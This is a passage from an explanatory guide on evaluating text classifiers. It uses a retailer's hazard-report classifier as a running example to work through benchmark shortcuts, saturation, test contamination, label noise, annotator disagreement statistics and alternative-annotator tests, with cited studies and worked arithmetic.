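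A model may also reach the right label without doing the task. The ticket templates prevent one shortcut, which is a ticket that contains the name of the correct option. Another would be options that reveal the answer on their own. When the researchers showed models the list of support queues without the ticket, accuracy was between 7% and 24%, no better than always picking the most common queue.

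They also did the reverse, showing the ticket but leaving the queue descriptions blank. Jev still chose the right queue 87% of the time, and the Kev models 91% to 92%, because a queue name such as "billing" gives enough information. The queue question therefore hardly tests whether a model reads the descriptions.

The retailer has the same problem with the name "hazard". Its staff can delete their definition from the prompt and run the test again. If the score stays the same, the test gives no evidence that the classifier follows the definition where it differs from ordinary usage, for example by counting allergic reactions. They would then need to add messages that the definition and ordinary usage would label differently.

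*TypedBench* "trades naturalness for exactness", and the loss of naturalness is considerable. The paper reports fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small older language model, on about 6,000 generated tickets and about 2,000 generated phishing emails. The fine-tuned model answered every ticket and phishing question correctly, although it saw only the texts and never the rules. *TypedBench* takes this as proof that the questions are solvable and that other models' mistakes are therefore real. That is fair for a model that has never seen the templates, but a model trained on them can get full marks without applying a rule.

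Generating fresh test items gives less protection against contamination than it seems to. The phishing generator can produce only about 590 different texts, ignoring changes in numbers. Before the researchers removed duplicates, 273 of the 500 test emails appeared word for word among the 6,000 training emails they had generated with a different random seed. A developer who trained on the generator's output could contaminate the test without opening the test file. *TypedBench* proposes to add real texts with human labels in future. Until then, a retailer can use generated messages mainly to check whether a classifier applies a rule.

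### When every model scores full marks

A test can have correct labels and no shortcuts and still be too easy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) defines saturation as the loss of the ability to distinguish the models of interest, not as any fixed score. It cites an analysis that rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Whether a test is saturated depends on which models are being compared. Jev and all three Kev models scored 100% on *TypedBench*'s queue question, so it can't help in choosing among them, but two versions of the smaller model Laya scored 85% and 87%.

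Tang and Zheng describe 63 contract checks that Jev and the systems compared with it all passed. They also describe a paper in which Jev gave 100 correct answers out of 100, as did five of the eleven language-model setups compared with it. The 100 answers came from only 20 scientific choices, each repeated five times.

Chance alone leaves room for a real difference. If a model's true error rate is $e$, the probability that it makes no mistake on $n$ independent questions is

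$$(1 - e)^n$$

A model with a 4.6% error rate still has a 5% chance of answering 63 questions without a mistake. A perfect score is therefore compatible with any error rate from zero to about 4.6%, and two models with perfect scores may differ by that much. With 20 questions, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 14%. Asking each question five times shows whether the model is consistent but adds little about how it would do on other questions.

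More questions would narrow the range, but they wouldn't help distinguish the classifiers if they were all as easy as the existing ones. Suppose a second hazard classifier also catches 98% of the reports that contain "fire" or another listed word, but only 40% of the rest. It would tie with the first classifier on the test set built by keyword search, however many messages the staff added. In use, it would catch 1,496 of the 2,000 hazards, while the first would catch 1,800. Jev likewise fell behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on a harder test, ContractNLI, which tests whether a contract supports a given statement. Jev scored 77.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.2%.

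Tang and Zheng therefore recommend in their checklist that researchers report how far apart the models' scores are and avoid claims of equality on saturated tests. A very simple program can show when a test is too easy. *TypedBench* includes one that only searches for fixed patterns of words, and it scored 99% on choosing the queue, so that question requires little understanding. If a keyword search does as well as the candidates on the retailer's test, the staff need harder messages. They should keep these separate from their ordinary sample, because a set full of difficult cases would make the classifier look worse than it will be in use.

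Easy tests are still useful. A classifier that misses "the kettle caught fire" can be ruled out, and the staff can rerun a short list of such messages whenever they change the prompt or the model. *TypedBench* keeps its easy questions as sanity checks and as a baseline for comparing results under rougher conditions. For instance, putting the tickets in capital letters lowered one Laya version's accuracy on the queue question by 30.5 points, while Jev and the two larger Kev models lost at most six points on any ticket question.

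A saturated test can be enough to choose a model. If the messages are a fair sample of what customers write and include many true hazards, and every candidate still classifies nearly all the messages correctly, then the task is easy and the retailer can buy the cheapest classifier.

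## How do wrong labels change the measured accuracy?

The staff who label the retailer's messages will make mistakes, even if the retailer samples the messages fairly and defines a hazard well. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites earlier studies in which people who sorted email into spam and legitimate messages got 3% to 7% of it wrong. The best spam filters of the time had error rates below 0.5% on carefully labelled email. Errors in the reference labels, called label noise, can lower a classifier's score or raise it, as with the misfiled kettle message. Some messages have no single right label, but assuming that each has one true category makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

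### When the errors are independent

Suppose the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the messages and the labels are wrong on a share $e$. With two categories, the classifier agrees with the label if both are right or if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If a wrong label is equally likely whether or not the classifier has erred, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

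With $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0.05$, the classifier and the label are both right on 90.25% of the messages and both wrong on 0.25%, so the measured accuracy is 90.5%. The measured error rate is therefore 9.5%, nearly twice the classifier's true error rate of 5%.

With more than two categories, two wrong answers can differ from each other. The usual simplification is symmetric noise, which *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) defines as wrong labels spread evenly over the other categories. With $k$ categories, a wrong label then matches a given wrong answer with probability $e/(k-1)$, and the measured accuracy becomes

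$$a(1-e) + \frac{(1-a)e}{k-1}$$

With twelve support teams and the same error rates, the measured accuracy is 90.3%. Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly, since staff confuse billing with account questions more often than with sales. The uneven spread has little effect on measured accuracy as long as the labeling errors and the classifier's errors are independent. Even if the label and the classifier gave the same wrong answer every time both were wrong, measured accuracy would only return to 90.5%.

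### When classifier and labeller make the same mistakes

The assumption that label errors and classifier errors are independent matters far more, and it is often wrong. If a customer writes only that the back of the phone no longer closes, a hurried employee and a classifier may both fail to recognize a swollen battery. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) expect label noise from both people and models to be systematic, with errors that depend on the item.

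Let $b$ be the share of messages on which classifier and label are both wrong. For two categories, the measured accuracy is then

$$a - e + 2b$$

whether or not the errors are independent. In the example, if the two never err on the same message ($b = 0$), the score is 90%. If they always err together ($b = 0.05$), it is 100%. The same 5% of wrong labels can make a classifier with 95% accuracy look five points worse or five points better than it is.

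Knowing the label error rate gives only a range for the measured accuracy. Cormack and Kołcz calculate this range for spam filters when 6% of the labels are wrong. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and one with a true error rate of 1% could measure anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter could have the lower measured error rate.

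A very high score on badly labelled data is a warning sign. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents sorted by type and estimates that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels, a model that repeated none of these mistakes could score at most 89.5%. A model that scored 98.8% would disagree with only 1.2% of the labels, so it would have to reproduce most of the wrong ones, and its true accuracy would be at most 90.7%. The audit also found that about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can repeat a wrong label by recalling the training page.

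### How a worse classifier can win

The retailer may care less about the exact score than about which of two classifiers is better. Independent label errors shrink the better classifier's lead but do not reverse it on average. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that if labels are right with probability $q$, the expected lead is multiplied by $2q - 1$. With 95% of labels right, a two-point lead becomes 1.8 points, which is slightly harder to detect in a small test.

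When a classifier makes the same errors as the labellers, it can outrank a more accurate one. Only messages where the two classifiers disagree affect their ranking. Suppose that among 1,000 test messages, only classifier A is right on 60 and only classifier B is right on 40, so A is more accurate by two percentage points. The retailer fine-tuned B on old labels from the same employees who labelled the test, and B has learned their habit of filing battery problems as ordinary complaints. On 24 of A's 60 messages, the label therefore matches B's wrong answer. Only two of the labels on B's 40 messages are wrong, so B scores higher than A on the test.

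A now gets credit for 36 + 2 = 38 of these messages and B for 24 + 38 = 62, so B appears to lead by 2.4 points. Those 26 wrong labels are only 2.6% of the test set. In Dorner and Hardt's analysis, the better classifier keeps its lead, on average, only if

$$(2q_A - 1)\,n_A > (2q_B - 1)\,n_B$$

where $n_A$ is the number of messages that only A gets right, $q_A$ is the share of correct labels among them, and $n_B$ and $q_B$ are the same for B. Here the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12 and the right side is 0.9 × 40 = 36.

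Wrong labels often affect rankings less than this example suggests. Cormack and Kołcz compared 17 spam filters on 80,476 emails with several sets of labels. The best filter had an error rate of 6.8% against labels from volunteers on the web and 1.8% against more careful labels from the organizers of a spam-filtering competition. When Cormack and Kołcz combined the filters' own classifications into a new set of labels, its error rate was 0.85%. Yet any changes in the filters' ranking were small enough to be explained by chance. The 0.85% figure may be too low because, as Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge, labels made this way favour filters that resemble the majority.

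### When the category is rare

Labellers may also make more mistakes in one category than in the other. For the retailer's hazard classifier, which catches 1,800 of the month's 2,000 hazards and raises 4,900 false alarms, the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Suppose the staff overlook 10% of the hazards, mark 1% of the harmless messages as hazards, or do both, and that within each category their errors are independent of the classifier's:

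| Labels | Labelled as hazards | Flagged among these | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90.0% | 26.9% |
| 10% of hazards overlooked | 1,800 | 1,620 | 90.0% | 24.2% |
| 1% of harmless messages marked as hazards | 2,980 | 1,849 | 62.0% | 27.6% |
| Both kinds of error | 2,780 | 1,669 | 60.0% | 24.9% |

With both kinds of error, fewer than 1.2% of all labels are wrong, but recall appears to be 60% instead of 90%. Mislabelling 1% of the 98,000 harmless messages adds 980 false hazards to the test set, so more than a third of the messages labelled as hazards are harmless. The classifier correctly leaves nearly all of these 980 unflagged, but each one it leaves unflagged counts as a missed hazard. Accuracy falls only from 94.9% to 93.9%, so it barely reveals the problem.

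Overlooked hazards leave measured recall unchanged only if the classifier catches them at the same rate as the other hazards. If the staff overlook the same 200 hazards that the classifier misses, the test set labels only the other 1,800 as hazards. The classifier flags all of those, so recall appears to be 100% instead of 90%. This is the more dangerous mistake, because the safety team would believe it was seeing every hazard report.

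*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated the same effect for medical imaging, where researchers often score diagnostic models against labels that a language model extracted from radiologists' reports. The simulation generated 10,000 cases at several levels of prevalence and varied how often the labels were wrong. At a prevalence of 10%, labels that wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as ill reduced the measured recall of a perfect diagnostic model to about 53%, because the labels marked 1,000 ill patients and 900 healthy ones as ill, and the model found only the 1,000. (The abstract gives this figure for labels that are wrong on 5% of healthy patients, but the result would then be 69%.) At a prevalence of 90%, the main distortion came from labels that missed illness. When they missed 10% of ill patients,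 the perfect model appeared to raise false alarms for about 47% of the healthy ones.

In the simulation, the diagnostic model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. Independence is more plausible in radiology, where the model uses the image and the labels come from the report, than at the retailer, where the staff assign labels from the same message the classifier receives.

Errors of this kind can also reverse a ranking by recall. A weaker classifier that catches 88% of hazards but flags 20% of everything else would have a measured recall of 64% on the labels in the table's last row, ahead of the better classifier's 60%. It scores higher because it flags more of the harmless messages that staff have marked as hazards. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) describes balanced error, a measure that avoids this problem by averaging the share of hazards missed and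 the share of harmless messages flagged. As long as label errors depend only on the true category, the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lowest on correct ones. The value itself is still wrong on noisy labels, where the better classifier's balanced error is about 23% instead of 7.5%.

### What audits of test sets have found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels of ten well-known test sets. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers judged each one selected for review. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches. In the IMDB film reviews, 2.9% were wrong. The 96.5% that both Jev and Qwen scored on IMDB is therefore close to the highest score a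 model could get without repeating labelling mistakes.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. But on only the images whose labels were corrected, the model that ranked first under the old labels fell to 29th, and ResNet-18, the smallest of a family of older models, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the systematic errors in the labels. The way these images were selected probably exaggerates the reversal, because the software that found them used predictions from ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as ResNet-18.

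These error rates are minimums, since the workers saw only labels that the software had flagged. Experts who examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet images judged 16% of the labels wrong, which raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of the additional errors were on images that fitted two classes.

Later audits relabelled the images directly. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had trained annotators list every relevant object in 31,250 images from 625 ImageNet classes. They then scored the same predictions against the old and new labels:

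| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | multimodal language model | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | trained on images with captions | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | trained on ImageNet's labels | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The multimodal language models, which read both text and images, gained up to 10.8 points. The models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained little or nothing, and SigLIP 2 overtook EfficientNetV2.

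Corrected errors account for only part of these gains. The new scoring also accepts any object in the picture as a correct answer, and it counts every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images that show no ImageNet class. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) extended the work to all 50,000 validation images and left out those without a valid class. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The gains were smaller this time, at 5 to 6 points for the multimodal language models and at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet's labels. SigLIP 2 still overtook EfficientNetV2 again.

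### Repairing the score

The safest fix is to relabel a random subset. The retailer could draw 400 test messages at random, whether or not the classifier's answers matched their labels, and have careful reviewers relabel them without seeing the old labels or the classifier's answers. If the reviewers label correctly, the classifier's accuracy on these messages is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy, whatever caused the old errors. For a true accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Comparing the old and new labels also shows how often the old ones were wrong. The subset is much less useful for estimating recall, because 400 random messages contain only about eight hazards.

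If the label error rate is known and the errors are independent, the staff can instead solve the first formula for the true accuracy. With a measured accuracy of $m$, it is

$$a = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

which turns the 90.5% back into 95%. To estimate $e$, two people can label the same messages separately. If each is wrong at random on a share $e$, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of them. Cormack and Kołcz's two sets of volunteer labels disagreed on 10% of the emails, from which they inferred an error rate of about 5%. Mistakes that both people make do not show up in this estimate.

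The corrected accuracy depends heavily on $e$. If the label error rate were 3% instead of 5%, the same score of 90.5% would imply an accuracy of 93.1%, and if it were 7%, an accuracy of 97.1%. A measured score of 97% with $e = 0.05$ gives an impossible accuracy of 102%, which suggests that the classifier shares errors with the labels or that $e$ is too high.

*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) extends this approach to precision, recall and messages with several conflicting labels. For a rare category, the labeling error rates have to be known precisely. If the retailer's staff wrongly marked 0.5% rather than 1% of harmless messages as hazards, measured recall would be 72% rather than 60%.

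Noisy labels can still be good value. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived how many of them are worth one perfect label when the labeller's error rate is known and the errors are independent of the classifier's. They found that the number can be surprisingly low. Comparing the variance of the corrected estimate with that of an estimate from perfect labels gives

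$$1 + \frac{e(1-e)}{a(1-a)(1-2e)^2}$$

noisy labels for each perfect one. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and labels that are wrong 5% of the time, this is 2.2, so quick labels are the better buy if careful ones cost three times as much. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, the number rises to 6.9, because the labels' mistakes then far outnumber the classifier's. Buying more labels only reduces random error and does nothing about mistakes that classifier and labeller share. For that case, Lam and Stork derive only an upper and a lower bound on the true error rate.

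A third way to repair labels is to use software to find suspect ones, so that people have fewer to check. The program used by Northcutt and colleagues flags items where a model gives the recorded label a much lower probability than some other category. In the experts' review, 41% of the flagged ImageNet labels were wrong, compared with 16% of the others. But there were about eight times as many unflagged images as flagged ones, so the program missed most of the wrong labels.

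*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for wrong labels in language model benchmarks, using a method adapted from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. It also found a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while comparable models agreed with 38%, which suggests contamination or too much tuning to the benchmark.

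Language models can also look for wrong labels, but in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, they missed about a third of those that a human annotator found. A fine-tuned classifier's predictions are particularly unreliable for finding wrong labels in its own training data. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until they had learned 99% to 100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Comparing the classifiers' predictions with the labels then found at most 1% of the wrong ones. The paper's own method, which examines how each example would change the model's weights, found 31% to 72%.

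### Why rechecking only the disagreements inflates the score

The easiest check seems to be to review only the messages where the classifier and the label disagree, since one of the two must be wrong. But this can only raise the score, because the classifier gains a point when the label was wrong and nothing changes when the label was right. Messages on which both were wrong still count as successes because nobody reviews them. With perfect reviewers, the new score is $a + b$, where $a$ is the true accuracy and $b$ is the share of messages on which both were wrong.

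Suppose 2,000 messages have been labelled, and the classifier and the labels are each wrong on 100 of them:

| | Errors independent | Most errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong on the same message | 5 | 60 |
| Disagreements to recheck | 190 | 80 |
| Score before the recheck | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Score after the recheck | 95.25% | 98.0% |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% |

When the errors are independent, the recheck leaves the score only a quarter of a point too high. When most errors are shared, it increases the overestimate from one point to three. It also finds only 40 of the 100 wrong labels, so the staff may overestimate the quality of their labels.

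The effect on recall can be larger. If the retailer's staff overlook 150 of the 200 hazards that the classifier misses, rechecking the disagreements leaves those 150 labelled as harmless. The classifier then appears to catch 1,800 of 1,850 hazards, or 97%, but it actually catches 90%.

In a case study by Kisel and colleagues, annotators rechecked images where GPT-4o had disagreed with their new labels. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own, so the careful first round had missed many errors. But scoring GPT-4o on labels corrected only in this way would be unfair, because the annotators never reviewed images on which they and GPT-4o had made the same mistake.

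To remove the bias, the staff can also recheck a random sample of the messages on which the classifier and the label agree. The table's second case has 1,920 such messages, and a sample of 300 would contain about nine shared errors. At that rate, all 1,920 would contain about 58, which would lower the rechecked score from 98% to about 95%.

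## What is the right label when competent people disagree?

Two careful employees can label the same customer message differently without either making a mistake. The arithmetic of label errors was based on the assumption that each message has one true category. Some messages don't, and the retailer's staff need to know why people disagreed before they can decide what to do with those messages.

### Four reasons for disagreement

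Each of these messages could split two employees who are labelling hazards:

| Reason | Message | Why the labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Three paragraphs about a late courier, then "and the plug sparked when I put it in" | One employee stopped reading before the last line |
| Vague definition | "The watch strap gave my daughter a rash" | The definition doesn't mention allergic reactions |
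| Missing information | "It gets really hot when I use it" | The customer doesn't name the product; a hair straightener should get hot and a phone charger shouldn't |
| Difference of judgement | "The bookcase wobbles a bit if you lean on it" | Both know the product and the rule, but one thinks the risk is too small to count |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* uses "vagueness" for a poorly defined concept and "ambiguity" for missing context. Either can leave a task without a single correct answer.

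Better instructions help most when disagreement comes from vagueness. Adding one line about allergic reactions settles how to label the watch strap message and every message like it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reproduces a detailed rubric for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, a goal that adds the day and "reading all the materials" scores 1, and one that names the five assigned articles scores 2. In a pilot, four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached an agreement above 0.85, though nobody measured their agreement without the rubric.

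An employee can't work out from the instructions which product gets hot. The instructions can include a "cannot tell" label, or the staff can attach the order record to each message. If they attach the record, the classifier needs it too, or the test will mark it wrong for lacking that information. A second reader does more to reduce plain mistakes than longer instructions do.

The bookcase is a harder case. A rule that furniture is a hazard if it moves when an adult leans on it would make the labels match, but the employee who thought the risk was trivial would still think so. Writing such a rule means choosing how many minor complaints the safety team is willing to open, so the safety team should write it.

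### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept using each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

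$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, estimated from all the labels pooled together. It also works with more than two annotators, with missing labels and with ordered scales.

Suppose two employees label 1,000 messages. Both flag the same 10, each flags another 10 that the other doesn't, and both leave 970 unflagged. They agree on 980 messages, or 98%. Each flagged 2%, so by chance they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, and alpha is almost the same.

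The two figures differ so much because nearly all the agreement is on obviously harmless messages. The second employee flagged only half of the 20 messages that the first flagged.

People have long disagreed about whether a figure like 0.49 is a fair description. Kappa's defenders argue that the employees' job is to find hazards, and that they agree poorly on those despite agreeing 98% of the time overall. Critics object that kappa depends on how common hazards are as well as on the annotators. Suppose two employees each catch 90% of hazards and wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, with independent errors. If 2% of the messages are hazards, they agree on 97.7% of messages and kappa is 0.57. If half are hazards, their agreement falls to 90.0%, but kappa rises to 0.80.

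Both sides are right about the arithmetic, so the staff shouldn't compare kappa on a random sample with kappa on a set enriched with hazards. They should report the four counts (10, 10, 10 and 970) so that readers can calculate any of these statistics. The counts also show how little evidence there is, since only 30 of the 1,000 messages were flagged by anyone. A rough 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.49 runs from 0.27 to 0.71.

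### Does human agreement limit the classifier's score?

A classifier can score higher than the level of agreement among annotators, although people often treat that level as a ceiling. Fang and colleagues write that it is unrealistic to expect near-perfect alignment from a language model if annotators reach only moderate agreement, which is sensible as a rough expectation.

Suppose 60% of all employees would call the wobbly bookcase a hazard. Two employees picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a classifier that answers "hazard" would match a random employee 60% of the time. Whatever the split, the most common answer matches a random person at least as often as two random people match each other. If the reference label is the majority vote, the classifier can match it every time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*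 that, on every item, a model that always predicts the majority vote agrees with the other annotators at least as well as any individual annotator does.

When the disagreement comes from mistakes, a classifier can exceed the employees' rate of agreement with each other by even more. If three employees are each right on 90% of messages and err independently, any two of them agree on 82%. A classifier that is always right would agree with any one employee on 90% of messages and with the majority of the three on 97%.

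Some models match or beat the average human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that has a correct label and several people's answers for each picture. The average person was right 94% of the time, and nine of the 45 combinations of model and prompting technique were at least as accurate.

Accuracy has a real ceiling when the input lacks information needed to choose the label. If half the customers who write "It gets really hot when I use it" own a phone charger and half own a hair straightener, nobody who sees only that sentence can be right more than half the time. The ceiling is also low when each reference label comes from one person and people's judgements differ. On the bookcase, no classifier could expect to match a random employee more than 60% of the time.

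### Choosing what to record

Suppose ten employees label the bookcase message, and six of them call it a hazard. The staff have four options.

A majority vote gives the label "hazard". Voting takes little effort, works with every metric and removes scattered mistakes. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, cautions that averaging human raters cancels their errors only if the errors are symmetric and the raters are numerous, so a habit that most employees share would survive the vote. The vote can also overrule the person who knows best. Calderon and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognizes the offence. At the retailer, the one employee who is a parent may be the only person who sees that a loose button could choke a baby.

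In expert adjudication, a product safety engineer chooses the label for each disputed message. This works well when the disagreement comes from mistakes or vague definitions, especially if the engineer writes down a reason that can become a rule. When the disagreement is a difference of judgement, adjudication replaces ten opinions with one, and the classifier's score then measures agreement with that engineer.

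The staff can also keep the distribution, 60% to 40%, and compare it with the classifier's probabilities. A classifier that returns 0.6 then does better than one that returns 0.99. This comparison needs many annotators, because three people can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. It also changes the meaning of the score, since 60% of employees seeing a hazard doesn't mean the bookcase has a 60% chance of hurting someone.

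Finally, the staff can accept more than one label as correct. If there are only two categories and they accept both for a message, any answer is correct, so that message no longer tests the classifier. Doing this for every difficult message would raise the score without improving the classifier, so the staff should report how many messages they treated this way.

Whichever they choose, they should keep the individual labels. Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark has up to six annotations per item, ask benchmark builders to disclose how many annotators they used, how expert the annotators were, and how much they disagreed.

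### When one person would accept either label

Disagreement between people can hide uncertainty within each of them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the evaluation of language models that judge the output of other AI systems. Evaluators usually check such a judge against people who had to pick exactly one rating (forced choice). The alternative is to ask each person for a "response set" of every rating they consider reasonable.

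Suppose 100 employees read the message about the hot product. Thirty would accept only "hazard", 40 only "no hazard", and 30 either label. If they must choose one and those 30 split evenly, "no hazard" wins 55 to 45. Yet 60 of the 100 consider "hazard" a reasonable label, and a cautious safety team would want to see the message. The vote would be the same if 45 employees accepted only "hazard" and 55 only "no hazard". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions state which option to pick when several fit.

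They then ran 11 rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity and factual consistency, and asked each model for both kinds of answer. The models differed widely in how they settled ambiguous cases. When rating the fluency of summaries, a model that had chosen the negative rating would also accept the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

In the final version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper, which used nine models, the judge selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last on toxicity, but Mistral Small was the best at reproducing people's decisions about which content to filter.

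The human data in this comparison were partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the response sets under a range of assumptions about how people resolve doubt. The results therefore show how badly a ranking can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does.

In any case, the advice takes little work to follow. The retailer can add a third option, "could be a hazard, depending on the product", and a rule for when to use it. If it already has forced-choice labels, its staff can collect both forced choices and response sets for a subset of items. In the experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If the retailer has only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers instead of majority votes.

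### Is the classifier as good as another annotator?

When there is no agreed right answer, the retailer can check whether the classifier could serve as another labeller. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test for this. It needs at least three people to label the same items, usually 50 to 100.

The evaluator sets one annotator aside and credits each item to that person or the model, whichever agrees with more of the remaining annotators. Ties count for both. The model beats the person if its share of credited items is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The evaluator repeats this for every annotator, corrects for the number of comparisons, and passes the model if it beats at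 least half of them.

The allowance strongly affects the result. Suppose that on 100 messages an employee is closer to the colleagues on 12, the classifier is closer on 8, and the rest are ties. The employee is then at least as close as the classifier on 92% of messages, and the classifier is at least as close as the employee on 88%. With an allowance of 0.15, the classifier wins comfortably (p < 0.01), although it did slightly worse. Passing therefore means that the classifier is not much worse than a typical annotator.

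On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models in the study passed with at least one prompting method. The results varied even within a task. On pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The basic test is nearly useless for rare categories. In 100 random customer messages, about two report hazards. A program that never flags anything ties with a perfect employee on the other 98 and loses by only two points, which is far inside the allowance, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a set of summaries. People gave 89% of them the top score for consistency, and the only model to pass also gave the top score nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the items to correct for the imbalance.

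Omar and colleagues describe a successor that handles this better and doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly samples items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, $1 - \alpha$, after allowing for sampling error. If the human labels were perfect, substituting the program that never flags would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.5, so the program would fail.

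Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed when the models reasoned step by step, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompting technique. In 49 of the 71, replacing a person with the model raised the average agreement. Safety was one of the harder subjects. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, human agreement was only 0.20. Replacing a person with a model lowered it for ten of the eleven models, to between 0.06 and 0.16.

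A pass means little if the annotators barely agree. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Neither test measures how many hazards the retailer's classifier misses, and a classifier that misses the same hazards as its annotators can pass both.

### When the definition changes during labelling

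Staff rarely know their full definition before they start. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) describes this problem while presenting EvalGen, a tool that uses people's grades of a model's outputs to choose automatic checks. People needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, and some criteria depended on the outputs they had seen. The paper calls this "criteria drift". Hansen (2026) also lists learning during the task among the reasons human labels are inconsistent.

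At the retailer, somebody may have labelled 800 of 2,000 messages before the watch strap case comes up and the team decides that allergic reactions count. Suppose the 2,000 messages contain 40 other hazards and 10 allergic reactions, four of them among the first 800. If nobody relabels those 800, the test set has 46 labelled hazards and follows two definitions, so no classifier that applies one definition consistently can get a perfect score. A classifier that applies the new definition perfectly gets four false alarms and a precision of 92%. One that applies the old definition perfectly appears to miss six hazards, for a recall of 87%.

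The staff therefore have to redo the earlier labels, though seldom all of them. A wider definition can only turn harmless messages into hazards, so they need to reread the messages they labelled as harmless, nearly all of the 800 here. If the definition is narrower, they need to reread only the messages labelled as hazards, perhaps 16 of the 800, which takes a few minutes. Recording the definition's version next to each label makes the outdated ones easy to find.

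Changing the definition takes less work early on. The staff can label a pilot batch of a few hundred messages, discuss their disagreements, settle the wording and then label a fresh batch for the test. They should do this without looking at the classifier's answers. If they read its output while refining the definition, they may fit the definition to those answers, which would inflate the classifier's test score.

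## Can models supply the labels?

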